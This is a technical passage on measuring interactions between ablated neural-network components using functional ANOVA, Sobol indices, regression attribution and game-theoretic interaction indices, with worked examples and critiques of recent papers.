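In GENERator, a model that generates DNA sequences, the two components were instead a single row at the first position in the sequence and the same row at all later positions. Ablating the row everywhere raised the loss by 2.369. Ablating it only at the first position raised the loss by 2.337, and ablating it only at later positions raised it by 0.001. The two effects are very nearly additive, with an interaction of about +0.03, even though one of them is large.

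Tzanakakis and colleagues call the multi-row results "single-model existence proofs, not population claims". They chose the rows for their extreme outputs, and the pairs come from one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B and one small set of rows in DNABERT-2. The experiments show that estimates from single ablations can be off by a factor of 72 or get the direction of an effect wrong, but they do not estimate how often this happens among ordinary components.

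## Functional ANOVA and the share of variation that is additive

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance, applied to a function) measures how much interactions matter across a whole network. Epistasis can't show this because it describes one pair or small set of components at a time, and a network may have a few large interactions among thousands of components whose effects nearly add up. When an experimenter runs a network under many masks, the score varies from run to run. Functional ANOVA splits the variance of the score into a part due to single components, a part due to pairs, a part due to triples, and so on. The part due to single components is the share that an additive model can explain.

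### Splitting a function into uncorrelated terms

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948, and Ilya Sobol used it in 1993 to define measures of how much each input of a function matters, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) recounts. Engineers use the decomposition to find which uncertain inputs cause most of the uncertainty in a simulation's output.

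Take a function f of several random inputs that are independent of one another. The decomposition writes f as a constant, plus a term for each input, plus a term for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a single term for all the inputs together:

f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The constant f₀ is the average of f. The term for one input is the change in that average when the input's value becomes known:

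fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀,

where E[f | xᵢ] is the average of f with xᵢ held fixed and all the other inputs varying. The term for a pair is what remains after subtracting everything that the two inputs account for separately:

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀.

The same rule applies to larger sets. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, write the general term as a sum of these averages with alternating signs. This inclusion–exclusion pattern also defines epistasis of any order, which uses individual measurements instead of averages.

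Each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, whatever values the others have. For example, averaging fᵢⱼ over xⱼ turns E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] into E[f | xᵢ] and makes fⱼ vanish, which leaves E[f | xᵢ] − fᵢ − f₀ = 0. Now multiply the terms for two different sets of inputs. At least one input belongs to only one of the sets. Averaging the product over that input first leaves one factor unchanged and reduces the other to zero, so the product averages to zero and the two terms are uncorrelated. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances:

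Var(f) = Σ Var(fᵢ) + Σ Var(fᵢⱼ) + …

The argument holds only if the inputs are independent. If the distribution of xⱼ depended on xᵢ, the pair term would no longer average to zero over xⱼ.

In an ablation experiment, the inputs are the entries of the mask, and f is the network's score on a fixed set of prompts. The experimenter can decide at random, separately for each component, whether to ablate it, so the inputs are independent by design. In most other applications, independence has to be assumed, and the assumption is often doubtful.

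### The Walsh–Fourier form

The terms become very simple if the coins are fair. Let xᵢ be +1 when component i stays in place and −1 when the experimenter ablates it. A function of one such variable can average to zero only if its two values are opposite, so it must be a constant times xᵢ. Applying this to each input in a set S in turn shows that

f_S = c_S · (the product of xᵢ over all i in S).

The coefficient c_S is the average, over all masks, of the score times the same product. Every other term averages to zero when multiplied by this product because the two are uncorrelated. The product is always +1 or −1 and has a mean of zero, so its variance is 1 and the variance of the term is c_S².

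The full set of coefficients is the Walsh–Fourier transform of the ablation data. Ferrere and colleagues point out that Fourier analysis of a function of binary inputs is equivalent to functional ANOVA when the inputs are independent and equally likely to take either value, a condition that real data rarely meet. An ablation experiment can meet it by ablating each component independently with probability 1/2.

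For the three-component network with score 2·max(a, b) + c, let x, y and z be the ±1 entries for A, B and C. The transform is

score = 2 + x/2 + y/2 − xy/2 + z/2.

The coefficient of xy, for instance, is the average of xy times the score over the eight rows in the table of masks, which is (3 − 3 − 3 + 2 + 1 − 2 − 2 + 0)/8 = −4/8 = −1/2. Each background-averaged effect is a constant multiple of the corresponding coefficient. The average damage from ablating A is twice A's coefficient, and the averaged interaction of A and B, measured on damage, is −4 times the coefficient of xy.

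### What an R² of 0.75 can hide

Each of the four coefficients in the example has a square of 1/4, so the total variance is 1 and each term accounts for 25% of it. The best additive model omits only the xy term, so its R² is 0.75.

Although that looks like a fairly good fit, the model is wrong by half a point on every mask. It predicts 3.5 for the intact network, which scores 3, and it predicts that removing A from the intact network lowers the score by one point, when the score doesn't change.

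Adding up the single damages gives a different additive model. It is exactly right on six of the eight masks. On the two where both A and B are missing, it predicts no damage from losing them when the true damage is 2, so its R² is 0. A researcher who found that an additive model explained 75% of the variance, and concluded that single damages could be added up, would miss all the damage from losing A and B, the only pair that interacts.

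In a larger network, R² can make the interaction even harder to notice. Suppose the network has the same backup pair and 20 independent components like C. The total variance is 5.75, of which the interaction accounts for 0.25. The best additive model therefore has an R² of 0.96, even though losing both A and B still lowers performance by 2 points.

### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol's indices divide the variance among individual components. The first-order index of component i is the share that comes from its own term, Var(fᵢ)/Var(f). The total index, which *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* credits to Homma and Saltelli (1996), adds the shares of every interaction involving i.

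| Component | Single damage | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| B | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| C | 1 | 25% | 25% |

The first-order indices add up to 75%, the R² of the best additive model. The total indices add up to 125% because the interaction between A and B counts towards both A's total and B's. The difference between a component's two indices is the share of variance due to its interactions with other components. C's two indices are equal, so it has no interactions.

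The total index is especially useful for finding backups, and *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) notes that it can be measured without the full decomposition. The experimenter draws a random mask and records the score, then tosses the coin for component i again, keeps the rest of the mask fixed and records the new score. The total index is half the average squared difference between the two scores, divided by the variance of the score. In the example, the new toss changes A's state half of the time, and this changes the score by 2 points if B is missing, which is also half of the time. Half the average squared difference is therefore ½ × ½ × ½ × 2² = 0.5, or 50% of the variance.

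Each comparison takes two runs, however many components the network has. If the total index is exactly zero, the component does not change the score in any combination the masks can produce. A single damage of zero shows only that removing the component from the intact network leaves the score unchanged. An estimate from a limited number of masks is less conclusive, because it can miss a component that matters only when several others are missing.

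### The ablation rate changes the shares

Nothing requires the coins to be fair. Let q be the probability of ablating each component, and let u and v equal 1 when the experimenter ablates A and B respectively, and 0 otherwise. The two components together contribute 2 − 2uv to the score. Writing u and v as departures from their average value q gives

2uv = 2q² + 2q(u − q) + 2q(v − q) + 2(u − q)(v − q).

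Both u and v have a variance of q(1 − q). Each of the two single terms therefore has a variance of 4q³(1 − q), and the interaction has a variance of 4q²(1 − q)². Of the variance that A and B cause, the share due to their interaction is

(1 − q)/(1 + q).

| Chance of ablating each component | Average damage from ablating A | Interaction's share of the variance caused by A and B | R² of the best additive model, including C |
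|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 82% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 98% | 0.96 |

The network is the same in every row. When ablations are rare, B is nearly always in place, so losing A hardly ever matters, and almost all the variance from the pair comes from the few runs that ablate both. As the ablation rate q approaches zero, the average damage from ablating A approaches the damage from ablating A alone in the intact network, which is 0. Raising the ablation rate from near zero to one half therefore shifts the measure from epistasis relative to the intact network to epistasis averaged equally over all backgrounds.

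R², in the last column, doesn't track the column before it. It happens to be 0.75 at ablation rates of both 50% and 10%, though the interaction's share of the variance from A and B rises from 33% to 82%. At 1%, R² reaches 0.96 because A and B are both missing in only one mask in 10,000 and C causes most of the remaining variance. An additive model's R² therefore means little unless the paper also gives the ablation rate, and a high R² at a low rate is weak evidence that the model predicts joint ablations well.

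### When the masks are correlated

Experimenters don't always draw components independently. They may ablate neighbouring components together, or ablate a fixed number in every run, which makes each component slightly less likely to be chosen once another has been. Giles Hooker proposed a version of functional ANOVA in 2007 that still works in such cases. Each term only has to be uncorrelated with functions of some, but not all, of its inputs. For example, the interaction of A and B must be uncorrelated with any function of A alone or B alone, but the terms for A and B may be correlated with each other. The variance then includes covariances between terms, as *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) shows.

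Suppose the experimenter ablates A and B half of the time each, but gives them the same state in three runs out of four. The correlation between x and y is then 0.5, and the interaction term becomes −(xy − 0.5)/2. Leaving C aside, the variance is 0.9375:

- 0.25 from A's own term and 0.25 from B's
- 0.25 from the covariance between those two terms
- 0.1875 from the interaction

The interaction's share has fallen from 33% to 20%, and a quarter of a point of variance cannot be attributed to A or B alone. According to *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013), the ordinary indices can mislead in this situation.

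Ferrere and colleagues derived an explicit form of Hooker's decomposition for inputs with a limited number of possible values, which includes masks. The coefficients come from a system of linear equations with one unknown for every possible mask. They consider an exact solution practical up to about 10,000 combinations, or 13 components that are each kept or ablated. They also prove that the decomposition is unique if every mask can occur. This condition fails if, for example, an experimenter always ablates A and B together, and no analysis could then divide the damage between them. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) covers continuous inputs, which could describe components that an experimenter weakens by varying amounts.

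### Fitting an additive model to random ablations

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) reports the largest test of how well additive models predict the effects of ablations. Its method, COAR (component attribution via regression), fits a separate linear model for each input, such as one image. It ablates a random selection of components, records the network's output on that input, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Linear regression then finds the constant and the score for each component that best predict the output from the set of ablated components.

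Shah and colleagues ablated components by setting their weights to zero. For classifiers, the output was the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. They chose the ablation rate as a compromise, since removing too many components leaves a network that no longer resembles the original. They ablated 10% or 5% of the components in their image classifiers and 2.5% in language models.

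They then tested the fitted models on held-out ablations. For each input, they computed the correlation between predicted and true outputs over many new masks, then averaged these correlations over inputs.

| Network and task | Components | Masks per input | Share ablated | Average correlation | Its square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, classifying small images | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
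| ResNet-50, classifying photographs | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, predicting words in short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Phi-2, answering yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The last column gives a lower limit on the additive share of the variance. The additive share equals the squared correlation between the true outputs and the best additive model, and no other additive model can have a stronger correlation. At these ablation rates, single components therefore account for at least about half of the variance in the ResNet-18, on average, and at least 70% in GPT-2. Some of the remainder is error in the estimated scores rather than interaction, because ResNet-50 had only about four masks for each score and Phi-2 had fewer than two. In the image experiments, using a fifth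 of the data lowered the correlation from 0.70 to 0.65.

Shah and colleagues also tried predicting joint ablations by summing the effects of ablating each component alone. This was the best of the four alternatives they compared with COAR on the ResNet-50, but its correlation was 0.34, against 0.65 for COAR. Both methods add up one number per component, and they would give the same predictions in a strictly additive network. The gap shows that effects measured in the intact network differ greatly from effects averaged over networks with 5% of their filters missing, as they did for the rows of DNABERT-2.

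GPT-2's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.89 as the share of ablated components in the test masks fell from 5% to 1%. This could mean that GPT-2 is nearly additive close to its intact state. It could also be the effect in the last row of the table of ablation rates, where R² rises because the damaging combinations almost never occur. Correlations over random masks can't distinguish between these explanations. Correlation also stays the same when all the predictions are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive factor, so it doesn't detect those errors.

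Every training mask keeps the same number of components, so adding the same amount to every score and lowering the constant to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore determine the differences between components' scores, but not which components have a score of exactly zero.

Additive scores can still be good enough for choosing which components to remove. Shah and colleagues planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 by adding a small blue square to half of the aeroplane images in its training data. Adding the square to test images then lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. They computed COAR scores for ten pairs of images with and without the square, and used them to choose 25 filters to ablate. Ablating these filters raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most one percentage point. Because the filters were chosen deliberately,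 this experiment tests the scores in a way that random masks don't. It shows that the joint effect went in the intended direction, but gives little evidence about whether its size matched the sum of the scores.

Shah and colleagues call the linear form an "evident misspecification" and suggest trying models that allow interactions, such as decision trees. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, have since done so for attention heads. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, extend COAR's additive assumption with second- and third-order terms. Despite the title, they perturb a network's inputs rather than its components. Their networks classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in an accelerator. They nudged the measured motion of the particles in a jet 50,000 times, fitted a small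 flexible network to the resulting changes in output, and took its mixed derivatives as the interactions between particles.

In the Particle Transformer, which receives information about pairs of particles directly, the interactions had a correlation of about 0.3 with a standard physical measure of how energy is spread over pairs. In an ordinary transformer, the correlation was about zero. The fitted network reproduced the Particle Transformer almost perfectly (median R² of about 0.99) but the deepest ordinary transformers less well (about 0.85 to 0.88), so the comparison between the two kinds of transformer is less reliable than the figures suggest. Derivatives also describe very small changes, so they may miss interactions that appear only when something is removed entirely, such as most of the interaction between rows 264 and 294 of DNABERT-2.

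### Cumulants and Wick products

*Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) derives a closely related decomposition from the idea of covariance. Its inputs are the values that reach parts of a network, not the entries of a mask. To ablate a part, an experimenter resamples it, replacing its value with the one it has on another randomly chosen input.

The starting point is the average of a product of two random variables:

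E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

Cumulants extend this formula to products of more variables. MacLeod and colleagues extend it again by replacing the product with any function f. For two variables, they define a generalised covariance

K(X, Y) = E_joint[f(X, Y)] − E_separate[f(X, Y)].

In the joint average, both values come from the same random sentence. In the separate average, they come from two different sentences. An experimenter can measure K by running the network both ways and subtracting. For three variables there are five ways to group them, and the three-way term is

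K(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[XY|Z] − E[XZ|Y] − E[YZ|X] + 2E[X|Y|Z],

where each E is an average of f and a vertical bar separates values that come from different sentences.

K is zero if f is additive, since the average of a sum doesn't depend on how the values are paired. But it is also zero for every f if X and Y are independent, because the joint and separate averages are then the same. K would therefore be zero for independently drawn masks, even for A and B. A nonzero K requires both an interaction in the network and X and Y to be dependent.

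The Wick decomposition explains the output on one particular input instead of the average. Its term for a pair is

ω(x, y) = f(x, y) − E[f(x, Y)] − E[f(X, y)] + 2E_separate[f] − E_joint[f].

When f is a product, this reduces to (x − E[X])(y − E[Y]) − Cov(X, Y), which measures how far the two values deviate together from their averages, beyond their average joint deviation. When X and Y are independent, the last two averages are equal and combine into +E[f]. The result is the pair term of functional ANOVA, so the two decompositions are the same for independently drawn masks.

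The Wick decomposition and Hooker's differ when the inputs are dependent. The Wick terms can be computed from averages that an experimenter can sample, without solving a system of equations, while Hooker's version requires the probability of each combination of inputs. But MacLeod and colleagues prove only that each Wick product averages to zero, not that the terms are uncorrelated, so the terms don't in general divide the variance into shares.

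In a companion post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris connect the generalised covariance to the indirect object task. They argue that Wang and colleagues in effect measured something like K for the inputs to the name movers and to their backups, and found it to be large. The match is loose, because Wang and colleagues resampled the name movers but knocked out the backups. MacLeod and colleagues also advise other researchers, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!" They suggest that measuring interactions could help monitor deployed networks, since an interaction that was absent on the data the developers had checked might be a sign that the network is producing its answers in a new way. They leave this idea to future work and report no experiments testing it.

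## Shapley, Banzhaf and related interaction indices

Cooperative game theory divides credit for what a group of players produces together, based on what each possible subgroup, or coalition, could produce on its own. In an ablation experiment, the players are components, and the value v(S) of a coalition S is the network's score after ablating every component outside S. For example, in the three-component network with score 2·max(a, b) + c, v({A}) = 2.

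Measured on v, backup pairs have negative interactions and serial pairs have positive ones, the reverse of their signs in damage.

### Credit for single components

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule in 1953. Start with every component ablated, restore them one at a time in a random order, and record how much the score rises when component i returns. The Shapley value of i is the average rise over all orders:

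φ(i) = Σ [|T|!·(n − |T| − 1)!/n!] · [v(T ∪ i) − v(T)], summed over all sets T that exclude i,

where n is the number of components. The factor in the first bracket is the chance that the components restored before i are exactly those in T.

In the example, restoring A adds 2 points if B is still missing and nothing if B is already restored. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A has a Shapley value of 1. B and C also have Shapley values of 1, but ablating only A or only B causes no damage, while ablating only C causes 1 point of damage.

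The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Linearity:** if the score is the sum of two other scores, each component's value is the sum of its values for those scores.
- **Symmetry:** components that add the same amount to every coalition have equal values.
- **Dummy:** a component that never changes the score has a value of zero.
- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the difference in score between the intact network and the fully ablated one.

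The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every background:

β(i) = (1/2^(n−1)) · Σ [v(T ∪ i) − v(T)].

The Banzhaf value is the background-averaged effect that geneticists use. It is also 1 for A, B and C, but it can differ from the Shapley value. Suppose a network scores 1 if all three of its components are intact and 0 otherwise. Restoring A raises the score only if B and C are already restored, which happens in a third of the orders but in only one of the four backgrounds. Each component therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

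The Banzhaf values add up to 3/4, so they violate efficiency. They do satisfy the 2-efficiency axiom, which requires that when the experimenter merges two components into one, the merged component's value is the sum of the two separate values. Merging A and B gives a component with a Banzhaf value of 1/2, which is 1/4 + 1/4. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values of A and B add up to 2/3. 2-efficiency matters for neural networks because the division into components is partly the experimenter's choice.

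Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed its accuracy. Shapley values can therefore identify filters that matter, but they don't show which filters depend on each other. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives a simple example of this limitation, with two identical models as the players. Either model alone is worth 1, and both together are also worth 1. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, the same as if it had independently supplied half of the total.

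### Four indices for pairs

Detecting a backup takes a measure for pairs. The basic quantity is the discrete derivative. With the components in T in place, it is

Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ i) − v(T ∪ j) + v(T).

Δ can differ from one background to another, and the common interaction indices are weighted averages of Δ across backgrounds. Two of them, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, also depend on a maximum order, which is the size of the largest sets the analyst wants to score. With a maximum order of 2, the analyst gets scores only for single components and pairs.

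Suppose the experimenter keeps each of the other components independently with probability p, and let D(p) be the average of Δ over the resulting backgrounds. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, show that their index is an average of D(p) that gives more weight to small values of p. The other indices can also be written as averages of D(p), which makes the weights easier to compare. In the table, t is the number of components in T.

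| Index for a pair | Weight on Δ(T) | As an average of D(p) | Number for a single component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)! | Equal weight on all p from 0 to 1 | Shapley value |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(n−2) | D(1/2) | Banzhaf value |
| Shapley–Taylor, maximum order 2 | 2·t!(n − t − 1)!/n! | Weight 2(1 − p) | Its score when everything else is missing, minus the score with nothing in place |
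| Faith-Shap, maximum order 2 | 6·(t + 1)!(n − t − 1)!/(n + 1)! | Weight 6p(1 − p) | A regression coefficient |

The pairwise interaction measured on damage is −D(1), since it keeps everything else in place.

All four indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, extended from single components to sets. For pairs, many indices satisfy these axioms, even if efficiency is added, so each of the four needs a further requirement to determine it uniquely.

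The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices satisfy the recursive axiom, which defines the interaction of i and j as the value of i when j is always present minus the value of i when j is always absent. The indices measure how much the credit for one component depends on another. In the three-component network, A has a Shapley value of 0 if B is always present and 2 if B is always absent, so their interaction is −2.

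Neither index satisfies efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the intact network's score. In the same network, the three Shapley values and the interaction add up to 1, but the intact network scores 3. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley–Taylor index to divide the whole score among single components and pairs. It gives 2 to A, 2 to B, 1 to C and −2 to the pair A and B, for a total of 3. Its additional axiom, interaction distribution, requires that an effect that needs several components together adds nothing to the values of smaller sets, unless those sets are the largest size the index covers.

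*Faith-Shap* instead fits a number to each component and each pair by weighted least squares, predicting v(S) as the sum of the numbers for the components and pairs inside S. The weight on a coalition of s components is proportional to 1/[C(n, s)·s·(n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The predictions must be exact for the empty and full coalitions, which guarantees efficiency. With only individual components and no pairs, this regression gives the Shapley values, or the Banzhaf values if every coalition has the same weight and no prediction has to be exact.

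### One table of coefficients for every index

Once an analyst has measured v for every coalition, they can compute all the indices without running the network again. Each index is a weighted sum of the Möbius coefficients m(S), which are obtained by applying the inclusion–exclusion rule of epistasis to v, with the fully ablated network as the baseline. For a pure interaction among k components with m = 1, the table shows how much each index assigns to each pair of those components.

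| Index | Share for each pair | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/(k − 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(k−2) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/256 |
| Shapley–Taylor, maximum order 2 | 2/[k(k − 1)] | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/45 |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order 2 | 6/[k(k + 1)] | 1 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 3/55 |
| Interaction in the intact network, D(1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

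For single components, the Shapley value divides the interaction equally, giving each of its members 1/k, and the Banzhaf value gives each 1/2^(k−1).

*SPEX* (2025) derives the same indices from Fourier coefficients. If +1 again stands for a component in place, the Banzhaf interaction of S is 2^|S| times the Walsh–Fourier coefficient c_S. For A and B in the three-component network, this is 4 × (−1/2) = −2. The Shapley value of i is twice the sum of c_S/|S| over the sets that contain i and have an odd number of members, so pair coefficients don't affect it.

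*SPEX* codes a component that has not been ablated as −1, which reverses the sign of coefficients for odd-sized sets. The similar table by Butler and colleagues contains a misprint. It gives the Banzhaf interaction for a set T of any size as −2 times the Fourier coefficient, which is correct only for single components. The factor should be (−2)^|T|.

### How third-order effects appear in pair scores

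In the three-component network, Δ for A and B is −2 whether or not C is present. The four indices are all weighted averages of Δ, so each equals −2 for this pair. Every other pair has an interaction of zero.

They differ for the network that needs all three components. There, Δ for A and B is 1 if C is in place and 0 if C is missing.

| Index | Each single component | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
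| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, maximum order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | not reported |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | not reported |
| Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap, maximum order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Single components get −1/6, even though no component ever lowers the score, because the fitted model has only single and pair terms to represent a third-order effect. The pair terms add up to 3/2 for the intact network, whose true score is 1, so the three single terms must total −1/2. The fitted model is exact for the empty and full networks, but it predicts −1/6 with one component in place and 1/6 with two, when the true score is 0 in both cases.

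A pair score of 1/2 could therefore come from an interaction between those two components or from a larger interaction that includes them. Analysts can distinguish the two by raising the maximum order or reading the Möbius coefficients.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction exaggerates. If a network scores 1 only when all n of its components are present, its pair scores add up to n/2, or 3/2 for three components. *Faith-Shap* in turn criticizes Shapley–Taylor for computing every score below the maximum order from the fully ablated network. In its example, 11 workers produce nothing unless at least two are present. Each worker present then contributes 1 unit, but each pair loses 0.1 units through friction. Shapley–Taylor gives each worker 0, because one worker alone produces nothing, and divides the total output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair therefore gets +0.1,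 the opposite sign from the friction. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each worker and −0.091 to each pair.

This is a serious problem for neural networks, where a few components may well achieve nothing until enough of the rest are working.

Suppose a network needs any two of its three components, A, B and C. With C missing, A and B are both needed, so Δ is +1. With C in place, either one is enough, so Δ is −1. The Shapley interaction, the Banzhaf interaction and Faith-Shap with a maximum order of 2 all average these to 0, while Shapley–Taylor gives +1/3. Zero is the correct average of two opposite effects, although Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the Shapley interaction for it because the network's score depends on combinations of components. The +1/3 is misleading about the intact network, where Δ is −1 because A and B can substitute for each other.

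### Testing the conflation theorem

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that signed pair scores are the wrong kind of measure. Researchers commonly read a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. The paper's theorem concerns what such a score loses when it represents unique, redundant and synergistic contributions with one number.

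Their proof uses a model that takes three random bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. To remove a bit, they replace it with a random one. If any bit is removed, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its average is 1/2. With all three bits present, the output is fixed at 0 or 1. The Möbius coefficients of all single bits and pairs are therefore zero, and the coefficient of the triple is +1/2 or −1/2, depending on the input.

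The theorem divides pair indices into "faithful" ones, including Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, and "projective" ones, including the Shapley interaction. Faithful indices are supposed to give every pair a score of zero and so fail to detect the interaction, while projective indices give each pair +1/4 or −1/4.

The definitions only partly support this division. With a maximum order of 2, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair a third of the triple's coefficient, or ±1/6, and Faith-Shap gives each pair half of it, or ±1/4. With a maximum order of 3 or more, both indices give the pairs zero and the triple the full ±1/2, so an analyst misses the interaction only by computing the third-order terms and then ignoring them.

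The comparison also changes the score, because Aghilar and colleagues apply the standard indices to the model's output but their own measure to its loss. The expected squared error is 0 when all three bits are present and 1/2 otherwise, so by this score the model needs all three components. The Shapley interaction of the reduction in loss is +1/4 for every pair and every input.

In experiments with small trained networks, they report that their measure is about 411 times as large as the Shapley interaction. The theorem implies a ratio of about 2, since the synergy is 1/2 and the pair scores have size 1/4. Positive and negative pair scores probably cancelled when the researchers averaged them over inputs, which would explain most of the difference.

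Pair scores alone cannot show whether an effect comes from the pair, from a larger set, or from opposite effects in different backgrounds. Aghilar and colleagues describe the theorem as showing an exact failure on one minimal example, not a universal impossibility result.

Aghilar and colleagues also classify functional ANOVA and the Shapley indices as observational, meaning they describe associations in data rather than the effects of interventions. This is wrong for ablation experiments. When an experimenter sets the masks at random, the differences in score are effects of an intervention, and functional ANOVA divides up their variance. Whether an index is observational depends on how v fills in what is missing. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that Shapley–Taylor works with either a marginal game, where replacement values don't depend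 on the inputs that remain, or a conditional one, where they do. In their own experiments, Aghilar and colleagues computed the Shapley indices with interventional masking.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

Their alternative records the range of a component's effects instead of an average. Let L(T) be the loss with the components in T in place, and let the gain from i be L(T) − L(T ∪ i). Three numbers describe each component:

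- U (unique) is its smallest gain in any background.
- R (redundant) is its gain when everything else is missing, minus U.
- S (synergistic) is its largest gain in any background, minus its gain when everything else is missing.

By definition, U + R + S is the largest gain. The simple networks show how this works, with a rise in score counting as a fall in loss:

| Component | Gain when everything else is missing | Other gains | U | R | S |
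|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with B as its backup | 2 | 2 without B, 0 with B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C, independent of A and B | 1 | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any component, when all three are needed | 0 | 0 with one other, 1 with both | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any component, when any two are enough | 0 | 1 with one other, 0 with both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows separate the three kinds of contribution as intended. But the last two rows are identical, even though ablating one component from the intact network destroys performance in one case and has no effect in the other. This happens because R counts only losses relative to a component's gain when all other components are missing, so it misses redundancy that appears later. Different mechanisms can therefore also produce the same three numbers for each component.

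A better version, defined for pairs, takes the largest positive value of Δ over all backgrounds as the pair's synergy and the size of the most negative value as its redundancy. Each pair then has a synergy of 1, and its redundancy is 0 if all three components are needed and 1 if any two are enough. But a single unusual background can determine either value, including one in which most of the network is missing.

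To estimate Δ from a sample, Aghilar and colleagues use "diamond" sampling. They draw a background T and measure all four losses, for T, T with i, T with j and T with both, using the same replacement values. Noise common to the four measurements then cancels. Compared with drawing a new background for each loss, this reduces the variance of the estimate by

2 · (A − B)/K,

where K is the number of repetitions, A is the sum of the four covariances between losses whose sets differ by one component, and B is the sum of the two covariances between losses whose sets differ by two. If B is larger than A, diamond sampling increases the variance. This happened in the example with three bits, where separate sampling had only 0.86 times the variance of diamond sampling.

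For attention heads in GPT-2 small, separate sampling had between 108 and 9,807 times the variance of shared sampling. These ratios overstate the practical benefit of shared sampling. The ablation used fixed average activations, so the only randomness came from which other heads were missing, and an experimenter measuring an interaction would normally keep the same heads missing across all four runs.

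### All 1,024 combinations of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads from the circuit for the indirect object task: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token groups. They ran all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so they needed no sampling. In each combination, they replaced the output of each missing head with its average. They used 30 prompts for each of five random seeds, and the experiment took about 21 minutes on one CPU. They left the other 134 heads, including the backup name movers, in place.

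The table gives some of the results for pairs, in units of logit difference.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

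The first two rows fit the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, in which S-inhibition heads work in series with the heads that supply their signal. Redundancy near zero means that Δ was almost never negative in any background, including the one with all the other heads in place. Ablating both heads of such a pair in the intact network therefore does less damage than the two separate ablations combined, or very nearly the same amount.

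The circuit description left open whether the two sources of the signal add up or substitute for each other. The last row gives evidence on this for only one pair, heads 3.0 and 5.5. Their Δ was never noticeably positive and fell as low as about −0.23, so they partly substitute for each other. In a larger run with 26 heads, the 12 pairs of duplicate-token and induction heads had an average synergy of 0.198 and an average redundancy of 0.244, so the relationship varies between pairs or backgrounds.

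Aghilar and colleagues say that pairs of heads with the same role are mainly redundant, but in their results for the ten heads, synergy exceeds redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. In the larger run, redundancy is slightly higher for both groups.

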